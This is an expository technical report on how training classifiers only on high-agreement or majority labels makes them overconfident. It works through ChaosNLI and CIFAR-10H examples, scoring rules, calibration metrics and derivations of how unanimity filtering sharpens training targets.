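# Calibration costs of training only on high-agreement examples

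## What does it mean to be calibrated when people disagree?

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the model is calibrated at 70%. Classifiers, which sort photographs, sentences or medical scans into categories, also produce probabilities, and people use them to decide whether to accept an answer or check it themselves. A classifier is overconfident when its top answers are correct less often than their probabilities imply.

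Most classifiers learn from labels supplied by human annotators, who often disagree. Dataset builders tend to remove the disagreement before training, either by taking a majority vote or by keeping only the examples on which the annotators (or automated judges) agree. This is reasonable, because a label that five people give independently is probably good. But the minority votes also carried information about how sure anyone should be of a label, and a model trained without them has to base its confidence on other information.

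### One example, five votes

Natural language inference is a long-standing reading test for computers. An annotator reads a sentence and then a statement, and decides whether the sentence makes the statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one example, the sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral.

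A dataset builder can use those votes in several ways. A majority label keeps "entailment" and discards the other two votes. A sampled label is one of the five votes picked at random, so it has a 60% chance of being entailment and a 40% chance of being neutral. Both are hard labels, which name only one answer. A soft label keeps the annotator distribution for the pair, meaning the share of votes each answer received: 60% entailment, 40% neutral and 0% contradiction. Agreement filtering with a threshold of, for example, four votes in five removes the pair from the training set.

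Five votes are a small sample, though. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new judgments on each of 4,645 items from existing benchmarks and released them as ChaosNLI. About 3,100 of the items are sentence pairs like the one above. For the rest, annotators chose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. To screen out careless answers, the study required annotators to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40% of candidates for the sentence pairs failed. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and anyone who fell below 75% on the checks lost access.

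The 100 votes on the parachute pair split exactly 50/50. In another pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that a woman is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from one source benchmark and 32% of those from the other. Nie and colleagues had picked pairs on which only three of the first five annotators agreed, so labels change less often in ordinary data. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full benchmark sets.

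Even when all five original annotators agreed on a pair, other annotators could still disagree. In a pilot, researchers gathered 50 more votes on each of 100 such pairs. Entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone gives the same label, averaged 0.31 on those pairs, compared with 0.80 on the disputed ones.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose one model gives the parachute pair 90% entailment and 10% neutral, and another gives it 60% and 40%. This example uses the five original votes as the annotator distribution to keep the arithmetic short.

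Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy. Against a hard label, this loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that label, so with "entailment" as the target the 90/10 prediction has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. Against a soft label, it is −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The same prediction then has a loss of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins* that sampled labels give the same loss on average. Here, three draws in five give a loss of 0.105 and two in five give 2.303, so the mean is again 0.984, and sampling only adds noise around it.

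No prediction can bring the soft-label loss for this pair below 0.673, because the annotators disagreed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the loss above that minimum, here 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311.

The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. If the label is entailment, a prediction of 90% entailment and 10% neutral scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the label is neutral, the same prediction scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. When 60% of annotators choose entailment and 40% choose neutral, the average score is 0.66.

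| Score (lower is better) | 90/10 prediction | 60/40 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, majority label | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| Cross-entropy, soft label | 0.984 | 0.673 |
| Brier score, majority label | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Brier score, average over annotators | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| KL divergence from the annotator distribution | 0.311 | 0 |

Which model is better depends on the target labels. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that no other probabilities give a better expected score than the true ones. But "true" here means matching the distribution of whatever labels are used for scoring.

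Nie and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.04 between one group of 100 annotators and another on part of ChaosNLI. The language models they tested scored between 0.47 and 0.53, barely better than the 0.55 of a baseline that gives every label the same probability. DistilBERT, a compressed model, had the lowest divergence there but also the lowest accuracy, so picking the majority label well is evidently not the same as matching the spread of labels.

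Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated over a set of predictions. It groups them into bins by the probability of the top label, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through nine predictions about cats, dogs and toads. Two have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, with a gap of 0.045. Four lie between 0.6 and 0.8, with a gap of 0.0625. Three lie above 0.8, where average confidence is 0.87 but only two of the three are right, a gap of 0.2. The weighted average gives an ECE of 0.104.

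With ten bins instead of five, the ECE of those nine predictions would be about 0.18, so it helps to check the bins before comparing two ECE figures. A poor model can also have a low ECE. If seven pictures in ten show cats, a model that outputs "cat, 70%" for every picture has an ECE of 0.

This report often refers to two common adjustments, temperature scaling and label smoothing. Temperature scaling is applied after training. It divides the model's raw output scores by one fitted number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes 90/10 to 75/25 without changing the order of the labels. Label smoothing is applied during training. It moves a little probability from the chosen label to the others, for example changing 100/0/0 to 90/5/5. It moves the same amount on every example, whether the annotators split 5–0 or 3–2.

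### Two references for "correct"

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires a definition of the correct answer. When people disagree, the correct answer can be defined in at least two ways, as the majority's answer or as the answer of one annotator picked at random.

Which of two models is better calibrated can depend on whether they are scored against the majority label or a randomly drawn annotator's label. Suppose that on every item in a test set, 60% of people choose the top label. One model always predicts that label with 60% confidence. Its accuracy is 100% against the majority label, so its ECE is 0.4, but its accuracy is 60% against a random annotator, so its ECE there is 0. A second model predicts the same labels with 100% confidence, so its ECE is 0 against the majority label and 0.4 against a random annotator.

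*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a classifier that reproduces the human distribution on every item should count as perfectly calibrated, but that the standard measure, ECE, can penalize it. An "oracle" that looks up the votes is such a classifier. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence falls below 100% wherever people disagree. ECE counts the difference as error, which the oracle could remove only by giving the majority label more probability than its share of the votes. On ChaosNLI pairs, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model with ordinary training, had 0.14 and so looked better calibrated.

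The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so any objection has to be to the requirement. A forecast of a very large panel's verdict should be 100% in the 60/40 case, since such a panel will practically always come out the same way. ECE against the majority label measures that forecast properly. But most readers don't take a confidence score to mean that, and real panels are small. When five people from a 60/40 population vote, the 60% answer wins only about 68% of the time, so even a forecast of the verdict should stay well below 100%.

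In place of ECE, Baan and colleagues propose to compare the model with the annotators item by item. They offer three measures:

- Human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. For a 90/10 prediction and 60/40 votes it is 0.325 − 0.673 = −0.348, and a negative value means that the model is too sure.
- Human ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators do.
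- Human distribution calibration error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the same example it is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

EntCE cannot distinguish 60/40 from 40/60 because, as Pavlovic illustrates, swapping the labels leaves entropy unchanged. RankCS cannot distinguish 51/49 from 99/1. DistCE detects both differences, which makes it the most useful of the three, but it needs many votes per item. If the population splits 60/40 and each item has a single vote, the average distance is 0.48 for a 60/40 prediction and 0.40 for a 100/0 prediction, so DistCE gives the overconfident model the better score. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets lack the votes for a reliable estimate, and that a single distribution can hide subgroups with different views.

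Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the case against the majority label but keep ECE. They draw one label per item from the annotator distribution, compute ECE against the draws, repeat this 100 times and average. They defend this on practical grounds, since a user who compares the model with one person's judgment will see the gap between the model's confidence and how often that person agrees with it. That seems right, but the measure, like ordinary ECE, can miss errors on individual items when they cancel out. If half the items split 50/50 and half split 70/30, a model that gives 60% on all of them has an ECE of 0 against a random annotator, even though it is off by ten points on every item. Its DistCE would be 0.1. Tao and colleagues also report the Brier score and cross-entropy, which deals with most of the problem.

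### Three readings of "70%"

If a model gives 70% to the claim that a mole is malignant, that number could mean three things. It could be the chance that the claim is true, which biopsies of a hundred such moles would test. It could be the share of dermatologists who would call the mole malignant, which a poll would test. Or it could be the share of the model's own answers that come out as "malignant" over many runs, which running the model again would test. These numbers can differ because dermatologists can all be wrong, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. For a question like whether a joke is offensive, there may be no equivalent of a biopsy to test whether the answer is true.

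*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) documents how writers on calibration switch, without noticing, between treating a probability as the chance that the model is right and as the share of annotators who choose a label. They typically explain that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" could be the model getting the answer right or a person choosing that label. The ambiguity matters most when a model spreads its probability evenly over all the labels, which could mean that people are evenly split or that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. The paper recommends using the model's probabilities to represent the spread of human labels and estimating the risk of model error separately.

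The share of the model's own answers matters more for language models, which can state a confidence in words and answer the same question many times. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with a confidence from 0 to 100%. They scored these confidences against different references. ECE was between 0.07 and 0.10 against another run of the same model, and between 0.05 and 0.06 against the same model with the task arranged differently. It was 0.16 for offensive language and 0.11 for hate speech against the human majority label, and rose to 0.22 and 0.16 against one human annotator.

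So the confidence scores fit the models' own answers best. They also fit the human majority better than they fit an individual, as in the 60/40 example when a model is overconfident. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a confidence score "has no target-independent interpretation". They also found that average confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 percentage points when the same tweets were put six to a prompt, which is hard to reconcile with any of the three readings.

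### When to match disagreement and when to resolve it

The argument for matching the annotator distribution assumes that split votes reflect real disagreement. If some votes are mistakes, the distribution is the wrong target. For example, if annotators accidentally mislabel one picture in ten, a truck that everyone would recognize on a second look still gets about 10% of its votes for something else. A model that matches those votes is underconfident.

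Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study this case, in which every vote is a noisy report of one true answer. Using census income data, they simulated annotators who sometimes flipped the known label. Refitting a model's probabilities to the average vote raised its ECE against the original labels from 0.066 to 0.092. When they first estimated each annotator's error rates and corrected for them, ECE fell to 0.008. They saw the same conflict with real annotators on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with three crowd labels each. Fitting to the average vote cut ECE against the votes from 0.028 to 0.005 but raised ECE against the reference label.

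What counts as calibrated then depends on whether a given split is error or real disagreement. One workable definition of an annotation error is a label that its own annotator would withdraw on reflection. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this by having four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI pairs and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the anonymized labels and reasons, including their own. They stood by 88.6% of their own label-reason pairs.

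In one example of an annotation error, the passage reports little effort to convert local people in Asia despite the Jesuit presence there, and the statement is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, and one also chose entailment. On review, all four rejected entailment, including the one who had chosen it. A soft label with 20% on entailment would have trained a model to give entailment some probability, even though no annotator supported it after review.

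Much of the disagreement survived the review. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, where 1.00 would mean full agreement. The annotators read one another's reasons before deciding, so they may have withdrawn some labels because they were persuaded rather than because they had found a mistake.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data with a statistical model that separates item difficulty, annotators' lasting habits, momentary slips, and stable differences in how people read an item. The results depended on how they defined an error. When they counted departures from the consensus, items differed more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted labels that the annotator later rejected, items hardly differed (0.05) and annotators differed greatly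 (1.19), though four people are very few for estimating that last number.

They also suggest that a dataset builder could have annotators judge one another's labels before choosing. If all the annotators struggle with the same items, the task probably has one answer that is sometimes hard to find. If particular pairs of annotators keep endorsing each other's labels, the task probably has several defensible readings.

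In other cases the builder can decide whether annotators record their own beliefs or apply one written standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets. The group that reported whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed only a little more than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have produced the higher agreement.

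A company that enforces a written policy should therefore resolve a split vote, since either someone misread the policy or the policy has a gap, and both can be fixed. A researcher who wants to know how people react to a post should remove labeling mistakes and then match the split that remains. Filtering for unanimity neither resolves the split nor matches it. It drops both the Jesuit pair, where one stray label needed correcting, and the parachute pair, where a hundred screened annotators split evenly.

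## Why does keeping only agreed examples make a model overconfident?

Annotators are more likely to agree on the answer that more people favor. If 60% of people would call a comment rude, three people picked at random have a 21.6% chance of all saying "rude" and a 6.4% chance of all saying "not rude". If a filter keeps only unanimous examples, about 77% of the labels it keeps for comments like this will be "rude", and a model trained on those labels becomes overconfident.

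### What a model learns from many labels

Suppose a training set contains many yes/no examples that look the same to the model, and each annotator independently says yes to any of them with probability p. Let t be the share of these examples whose training label is "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average cross-entropy loss is

−t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this loss is (q − t) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below t and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = t. Training therefore pulls the model's probability toward the share of yes labels (the target), however the dataset builder arrived at those labels.

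A sampled label is a vote drawn at random, which is a yes with probability p, so the target is p. Soft labels have the same target because the loss is linear in the label, which makes the expected loss the same, as in the parachute example.

Hard labels do no harm here because their effects balance out. Each training step moves the model's raw score for "yes" in proportion to the label (1 or 0) minus q. At q = 0.6, a yes label pushes the score up by 0.4 and a no label pushes it down by 0.6. When 60% of the labels are yes, the pushes cancel out, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also calculate the variance of these pushes. For a yes/no example it is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so sampled labels make training noisiest where people disagree most.

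### Majority labels

A majority label changes the target from p, the probability that one annotator says yes, to the probability that most annotators say yes. With three annotators, either all three say yes (probability p³) or exactly two do (3p²(1 − p)), which adds up to 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.6, the target is 0.648 with three annotators, 0.683 with five and 0.846 with twenty-five. It approaches 1 as the panel grows, even though four people in ten still disagree.

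If a dataset builder pays for more votes per example and then reduces them to one label, the majority label becomes more reliable, but the trained model's predictions end up further from the distribution of annotators' votes.

### Unanimous labels

Under a unanimity rule with k annotators, an example survives if all of them say yes, with probability pᵏ, or all say no, with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Among the survivors, the share of yes labels is

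pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The formula is simpler in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Filtering changes the odds from p/(1 − p) to (p/(1 − p))^k, which multiplies the log-odds by k. At p = 0.6, the odds before filtering are 1.5. Requiring three labels to agree raises them to 1.5³ = 3.375, a probability of 0.771, and requiring five to agree raises them to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.59, a probability of 0.884.

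| Training labels | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled or soft | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Majority of three | 0.5 | 0.648 | 0.972 |
| Majority of five | 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.991 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.5 (keeps 25%) | 0.771 (keeps 28%) | 0.9986 (keeps 73%) |
| Unanimity of five | 0.5 (keeps 6.3%) | 0.884 (keeps 8.8%) | 0.99998 (keeps 59%) |

Measured by the increase in cross-entropy loss, the filter does more than four times as much damage to the 90/10 example as to the 60/40 one. In the p = 0.9 column, keeping only examples on which three annotators agree raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 729 to 1, and cross-entropy penalizes that heavily. A model that gives 0.9986 when 10% of annotators say no has an expected loss of 0.66, against a minimum of 0.325. At p = 0.6, a model that gives 0.771 has an expected loss of 0.746, against a minimum of 0.673. The order is reversed when damage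 is measured by the distance between the probabilities, which is 0.10 at p = 0.9 and 0.17 at p = 0.6.

With three annotators, the filter removes the examples with a 2–1 split. Among these, a yes majority is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a no majority, the same odds as for a single vote. At p = 0.6, 72% of examples split 2–1, and 60% of their majority labels are yes. The other 28% are unanimous, and 77% of their labels are yes. Together, the two groups give the 64.8% yes rate for a majority of three. The increase over 60% comes entirely from the unanimous examples, so keeping only those raises the yes rate to 77%.

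The same reasoning applies to looser filters, because a margin of d votes raises the odds to the power d. A filter that requires at least four of five votes keeps examples with margins of three or five. At p = 0.6, it keeps 42% of the examples and the target is 0.795, which is between the two unanimity figures.

Switching to soft labels after unanimity filtering doesn't help, because every remaining soft label is 100/0, the same as the hard label. A test set built with the same filter won't reveal the problem either. If the model assigns a 77% probability of yes to a group of test examples, and 77% of their unanimous labels are yes, it looks perfectly calibrated. The overconfidence shows up only when the model's probabilities are compared with annotators' votes on unfiltered examples.

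### When the sharper target is the better one

The derivation treats p as the right answer. If the minority votes are mistakes, confidence higher than p is justified. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be true, and ten annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently. In a 7–3 vote, the majority leads by four votes, and each of those votes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds on the majority's answer are therefore 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, which is far above the 70% vote share.

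*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in practice. Across 39 human-labeled datasets, vote shares were generally underconfident when compared with reference labels, with an average ECE of about 0.12. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates and combines the votes accordingly, tended to be overconfident. On 800 sentence pairs with ten human judgments each, ECE was 0.169 for vote shares and 0.068 for Dawid–Skene.

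When Singer and colleagues replaced the people with language models on the same pairs, the ranking reversed, with vote shares at 0.015 and Dawid–Skene at 0.089. A plausible reason is that Dawid–Skene treats annotators' errors as independent, while language models often make the same mistakes.

The table shows how far a rule moves the target, but not whether the move is an error. Moving the target from 0.9 to 0.9986 is an improvement for the accidentally mislabeled truck, but not for a sentence with a reasonable second reading.

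### The examples that disappear

When an annotator is equally likely to say yes or no (p = 0.5), keeping only unanimous examples doesn't change the target, since unanimous noes are as likely as unanimous yeses. But it removes three of every four such examples with three annotators, and fifteen of every sixteen with five. Losing these examples is a separate harm from the sharper targets.

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 examples at p = 0.9 and 1,000 at p = 0.5. Keeping only examples where all five labels agree leaves about 5,300 of the clear examples and about 60 of the evenly split ones. The disputed examples fall from 10% of the data to just over 1%. Their labels are still half yes and half no, but a network may learn little from 60 examples when training on thousands of others pushes it toward near-certainty.

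*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) distinguishes truly ambiguous inputs, which belong to an overlap between classes, from out-of-distribution inputs, which have too little similar training data for the network to generalize to them. True ambiguity depends only on the task, but filtering for agreement can make an ambiguous input out of distribution as well by removing similar examples from training. The model then has to extrapolate from clear cases, and nothing in its training data forces its predicted probability to be near 50%.

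How much harm this filtering does depends on the model. Suppose the log-odds of a yes vote are a weighted sum of an example's features, and the model is a logistic regression, which has the same form. Keeping only unanimous examples multiplies the log-odds by k everywhere, so with enough data the model learns weights exactly k times too large. It still predicts 50/50 examples correctly, because their log-odds are zero, and dividing its scores by k would correct its other predictions. A flexible network isn't guaranteed to extrapolate correctly to the 50/50 examples. Rescaling its scores after training, as Tao and colleagues do using annotators' votes, can correct general overconfidence, but a single rescaling can't teach it which examples people dispute.

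### If annotators err together

The numbers above depend on annotators voting independently. But annotators share instructions, habits and sometimes misunderstandings, so their votes are often correlated, even on examples that look alike to the model.

At a correlation of 1, three annotators always vote the same way, so the majority label is equivalent to a single vote and the unanimity filter keeps every example. The target therefore stays at p under either rule. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models the cases in between by giving the voters a shared probability that varies from case to case. The chance that a majority of three is right falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises. For three trading signals generated by language models, with a correlation of 0.96, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the signals were independent.

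In the same model, when three annotators must agree and p = 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 gives a target of 0.65, compared with 0.771 for independent annotators, and the filter keeps 64% of the examples instead of 28%. Correlation therefore reduces both the inflation of the target and the loss of examples. But it also makes filtering less useful, because the filter keeps any mistake that all the annotators share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would produce almost no such items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

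### If the network memorizes its labels

The argument that sampled labels are harmless relies on the model averaging over them, which requires it to treat similar examples alike or to see a newly sampled label on each pass through the data. A large network can instead memorize one label per example.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both extremes. In the "ideal fitted case", the network learns the true label probabilities. In the overfitted case, each input has one label drawn at random, and the loss is lowest when the network assigns that label a probability of 100%. Confidence is then 1 on every input, so ECE equals 1 minus accuracy.

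At p = 0.6, a network that has memorized a sampled label matches a new annotator's label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which makes its ECE 0.48. If it has memorized the majority label of three annotators instead, its ECE is 0.47. Once the network memorizes its labels, the choice between these two rules makes little difference to calibration, and the miscalibration comes from using hard labels at all. Soft labels are safer because a network that memorizes 60/40 still outputs 60/40.

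Feng and colleagues tested a standard correction for noisy labels and gave it the exact error rates, which are normally unknown. Accuracy still peaked early and then fell to the level of uncorrected training. When they trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network, the correction improved calibration, as expected from the ideal case.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh saw a milder version of the problem with human votes on small photographs. The loss against the annotator distribution was 0.503 when they drew a new label for each photograph on every pass, and 0.669 when they kept each draw for 50 passes. Drawing one vote per example and keeping it permanently is therefore riskier than the expected-loss argument implies.

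### What happens across a whole dataset

So far p has been a fixed number for one kind of example. A real model has to learn how p varies across examples, using the features they share. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) analyzes this problem for logistic regression.

In the basic model, each example is a list of numbers x, and the log-odds that an annotator says yes are a weighted sum θ·x. All m annotators use the same weights θ and vote independently given x. The direction of θ determines which examples get a yes, and its length determines how confident the probabilities are. Doubling every weight leaves the yes/no decisions unchanged but raises a probability of 60% to 69% and one of 90% to 98.8%.

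Cheng and colleagues compare fitting θ to every vote with fitting it to only the majority label of each example. With enough examples, both methods recover the direction of θ, but only fitting to every vote also recovers its length. Fitting to majority labels makes the weights too large by a factor that grows roughly as √m.

Fitting the majority vote of m annotators makes the logistic curve steeper by a factor proportional to √m, because the labels flip from no to yes across a narrower band of examples. Near the dividing line, where the log-odds s are close to zero, the probability that an annotator votes yes is about 1/2 + s/4. The share of yes votes among m annotators varies around that probability with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). The majority is uncertain only when the size of s/4 is no larger than about this standard deviation, so the band of uncertain examples narrows in proportion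 to 1/√m.

The calculated slope at the dividing line is 1.5 times as steep for a majority of three as for single votes, 1.9 times for five and 4.0 times for twenty-five. Keeping only unanimous examples makes it 3, 5 and 25 times as steep for the same panel sizes. If the votes are independent, filtering for unanimity therefore distorts confidence much more than taking a majority from a panel of the same size.

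Majority labels also make the direction harder to learn. A vote on a 50/50 example is more informative about the dividing line than a vote on a 99/1 example, whose outcome is nearly certain. With a large panel of m annotators, the majority label is nearly certain even for a 60/40 example, and only about one example in √m stays informative. The variance of the estimated direction therefore falls as 1/√m with majority labels, compared with 1/m when the model uses every vote. Ignoring constants, 100 annotators reduce the variance tenfold with majority labels and a hundredfold when the model uses every vote.

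The effect depends on how many examples lie near the line separating yes from no. If most do, the task is so noisy that majority voting loses little. If very few do, the majority labels become almost separable, meaning that some line divides the yes labels from the no labels without mistakes. Logistic regression then has no best set of weights, because larger weights always lower the loss, pushing confidence toward 100%. In the easiest tasks Cheng and colleagues consider, adding annotators even makes the majority-based estimate of the weights' direction less stable.

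Correcting the inflated weights afterwards requires information that the majority labels don't contain. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same majority labels could have come from a different number of annotators with a different relationship between features and votes. For example, a 64.8% share of yes labels could come from majorities of three annotators who each say yes with probability 0.6, or from single annotators who say yes with probability 0.648. Someone who has only the final labels can't tell which process produced them.

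### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of human votes. One of them, BlueBirds, has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels per photograph. They used a pretrained network to turn each photograph into 25 numbers, then fitted logistic regressions to the votes of 1 to 35 annotators, repeating the experiment 100 times. They measured calibration as the gap between the predicted log-odds and the log-odds of the actual votes.

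Using all the votes gave better calibration and fewer classification errors than using majority labels. More annotators reduced the classification errors of both methods.

The other set was CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The researchers turned its ten categories into yes/no questions, such as whether the picture shows a cat. On the full set the two methods barely differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the pictures and so the training labels were mostly identical. When the researchers tested only the 441 pictures with at most 90% agreement, the advantage of using every vote reappeared. This fits the theory, but it also means that majority labels can do little harm on average in a dataset where people rarely disagree.

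A third experiment simulated annotators for 60,000 photographs by drawing labels from a trained network's probabilities and varying the annotators' accuracy. Training on every label gave the lowest error. Dawid–Skene and GLAD, a similar method that also estimates how hard each example is, both beat the majority vote. Both did even better when the model trained on their estimated probabilities instead of their top labels. The experiment measured classification errors, not calibration. Its design also favored training on every label, because the fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the labels.

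All three experiments fitted fairly simple models to features from a pretrained network. They show that majority labels cause the predicted problems in that setting, but they don't show how large the problems are when a network learns its own features and can memorize labels. Cheng and colleagues note that their formulas do not apply to separable data, which is common in modern machine learning.

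### Why majority labels can still be the safer choice

The case for using every vote depends on the model describing the voting process correctly. Annotators differ in skill, and the probability of a yes may not follow a logistic curve. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by letting each annotator have a different curve, with the same dividing line for all of them. The table shows how each method behaves as the number of annotators m grows, for normally distributed features and ignoring constants.

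| | Every vote | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, correct curve | 1/m | 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction, wrong curve | stops improving | 1/√m |
| Inflation of the weights, correct curve | none | √m |
| Inflation of the weights, wrong curve | a constant factor | √m |

If the model assumes the wrong curve, extra votes eventually stop helping when it trains on all of them, because the remaining error comes from the curve. With majority labels, extra votes keep improving the direction of the weights, since which side of the line an example falls on doesn't depend on the curve's exact shape. This benefit is limited to classification. The weights still grow as √m, so the model's confidence becomes less accurate even as it chooses the right answer more often.

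A follow-up paper, *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025), shows that training on raw labels can fail far worse. It constructs data for which the best possible classifier is a straight line, but a linear model trained on the raw labels learns a line almost at right angles to it. A linear logistic model always becomes more confident further from its dividing line. If people are sure near the line and unsure far away, the model can't represent that, and training may tilt the line to reduce the loss.

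Majority labels avoid this when there are enough votes. As the number of votes m grows, nearly every label matches the answer most people would give, so the correct line separates the labels almost perfectly. Cheng and Duchi prove that training on such labels reaches the best possible accuracy in the limit, as long as the model class contains a best classifier and there are no exact ties. The proof relies on the loss approaching zero as the scores grow, and this same property destroys the calibration.

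That may be a good tradeoff for someone who needs only the most popular answer. Someone who needs probabilities can instead use a method that Cheng and colleagues also analyze, which estimates each annotator's curve or reliability from the votes and then refits the model on every vote using those estimates. If the estimates are accurate enough, the variance of the direction falls as 1/m again. But this method requires the individual votes, and a dataset builder who kept only the agreed examples has discarded the informative ones.

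## What did training on CIFAR-10H's human labels show?

Only experiments can show whether human votes also improve the calibration of neural networks that learn their own features. Many of them use CIFAR-10H, a set of votes that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) released with *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*.

### Collecting the votes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel photographs, each labeled with one of ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Peterson and colleagues collected new labels for the 10,000 photographs in its test set from 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person sorted 200 photographs. An obvious picture appeared after every 20 to check attention, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.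 The other 2,557 people made 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph.

The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are small. People rarely disagree about what a sharp photograph shows, but at 32 by 32 pixels a deer can look like a horse. Most of the disagreement comes from about 30% of the pictures.

### Lower loss, and less confidence in wrong answers

Since the votes cover only the 10,000 test photographs, Peterson and colleagues trained on those and tested on the 50,000 training photographs. They trained eight designs of convolutional network, the usual type for image recognition at the time, separately on soft labels from the votes and on CIFAR-10's original hard labels. For each design they ran ten-fold cross-validation, training it ten times with a different tenth of the pictures left out each time and averaging the results.

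They also tested the networks on less familiar pictures. The least familiar set, ImageNet-Far, contains photographs from the larger ImageNet collection that only loosely fit the ten categories, such as ibexes for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

| Average over eight networks | Original hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |
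| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, ImageNet-Far | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores the probabilities a network assigns. Cross-entropy falls both when a network is right more often and when its probabilities improve. Accuracy rose by only one or two points, so most of the drop in cross-entropy probably came from better probabilities.

The ImageNet-Far figures show how overconfident the hard-label networks were. A network that gives all ten categories the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. The hard-label networks did worse, at 2.9, even though they were right about half the time, so they must often have given the correct category a tiny probability. A network with the same accuracy that gave its top label 49.4% on every picture, and split the rest evenly, would have a loss of about 1.8. The soft-label networks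 only matched that loss, so on unfamiliar pictures either they were still overconfident or their confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were right.

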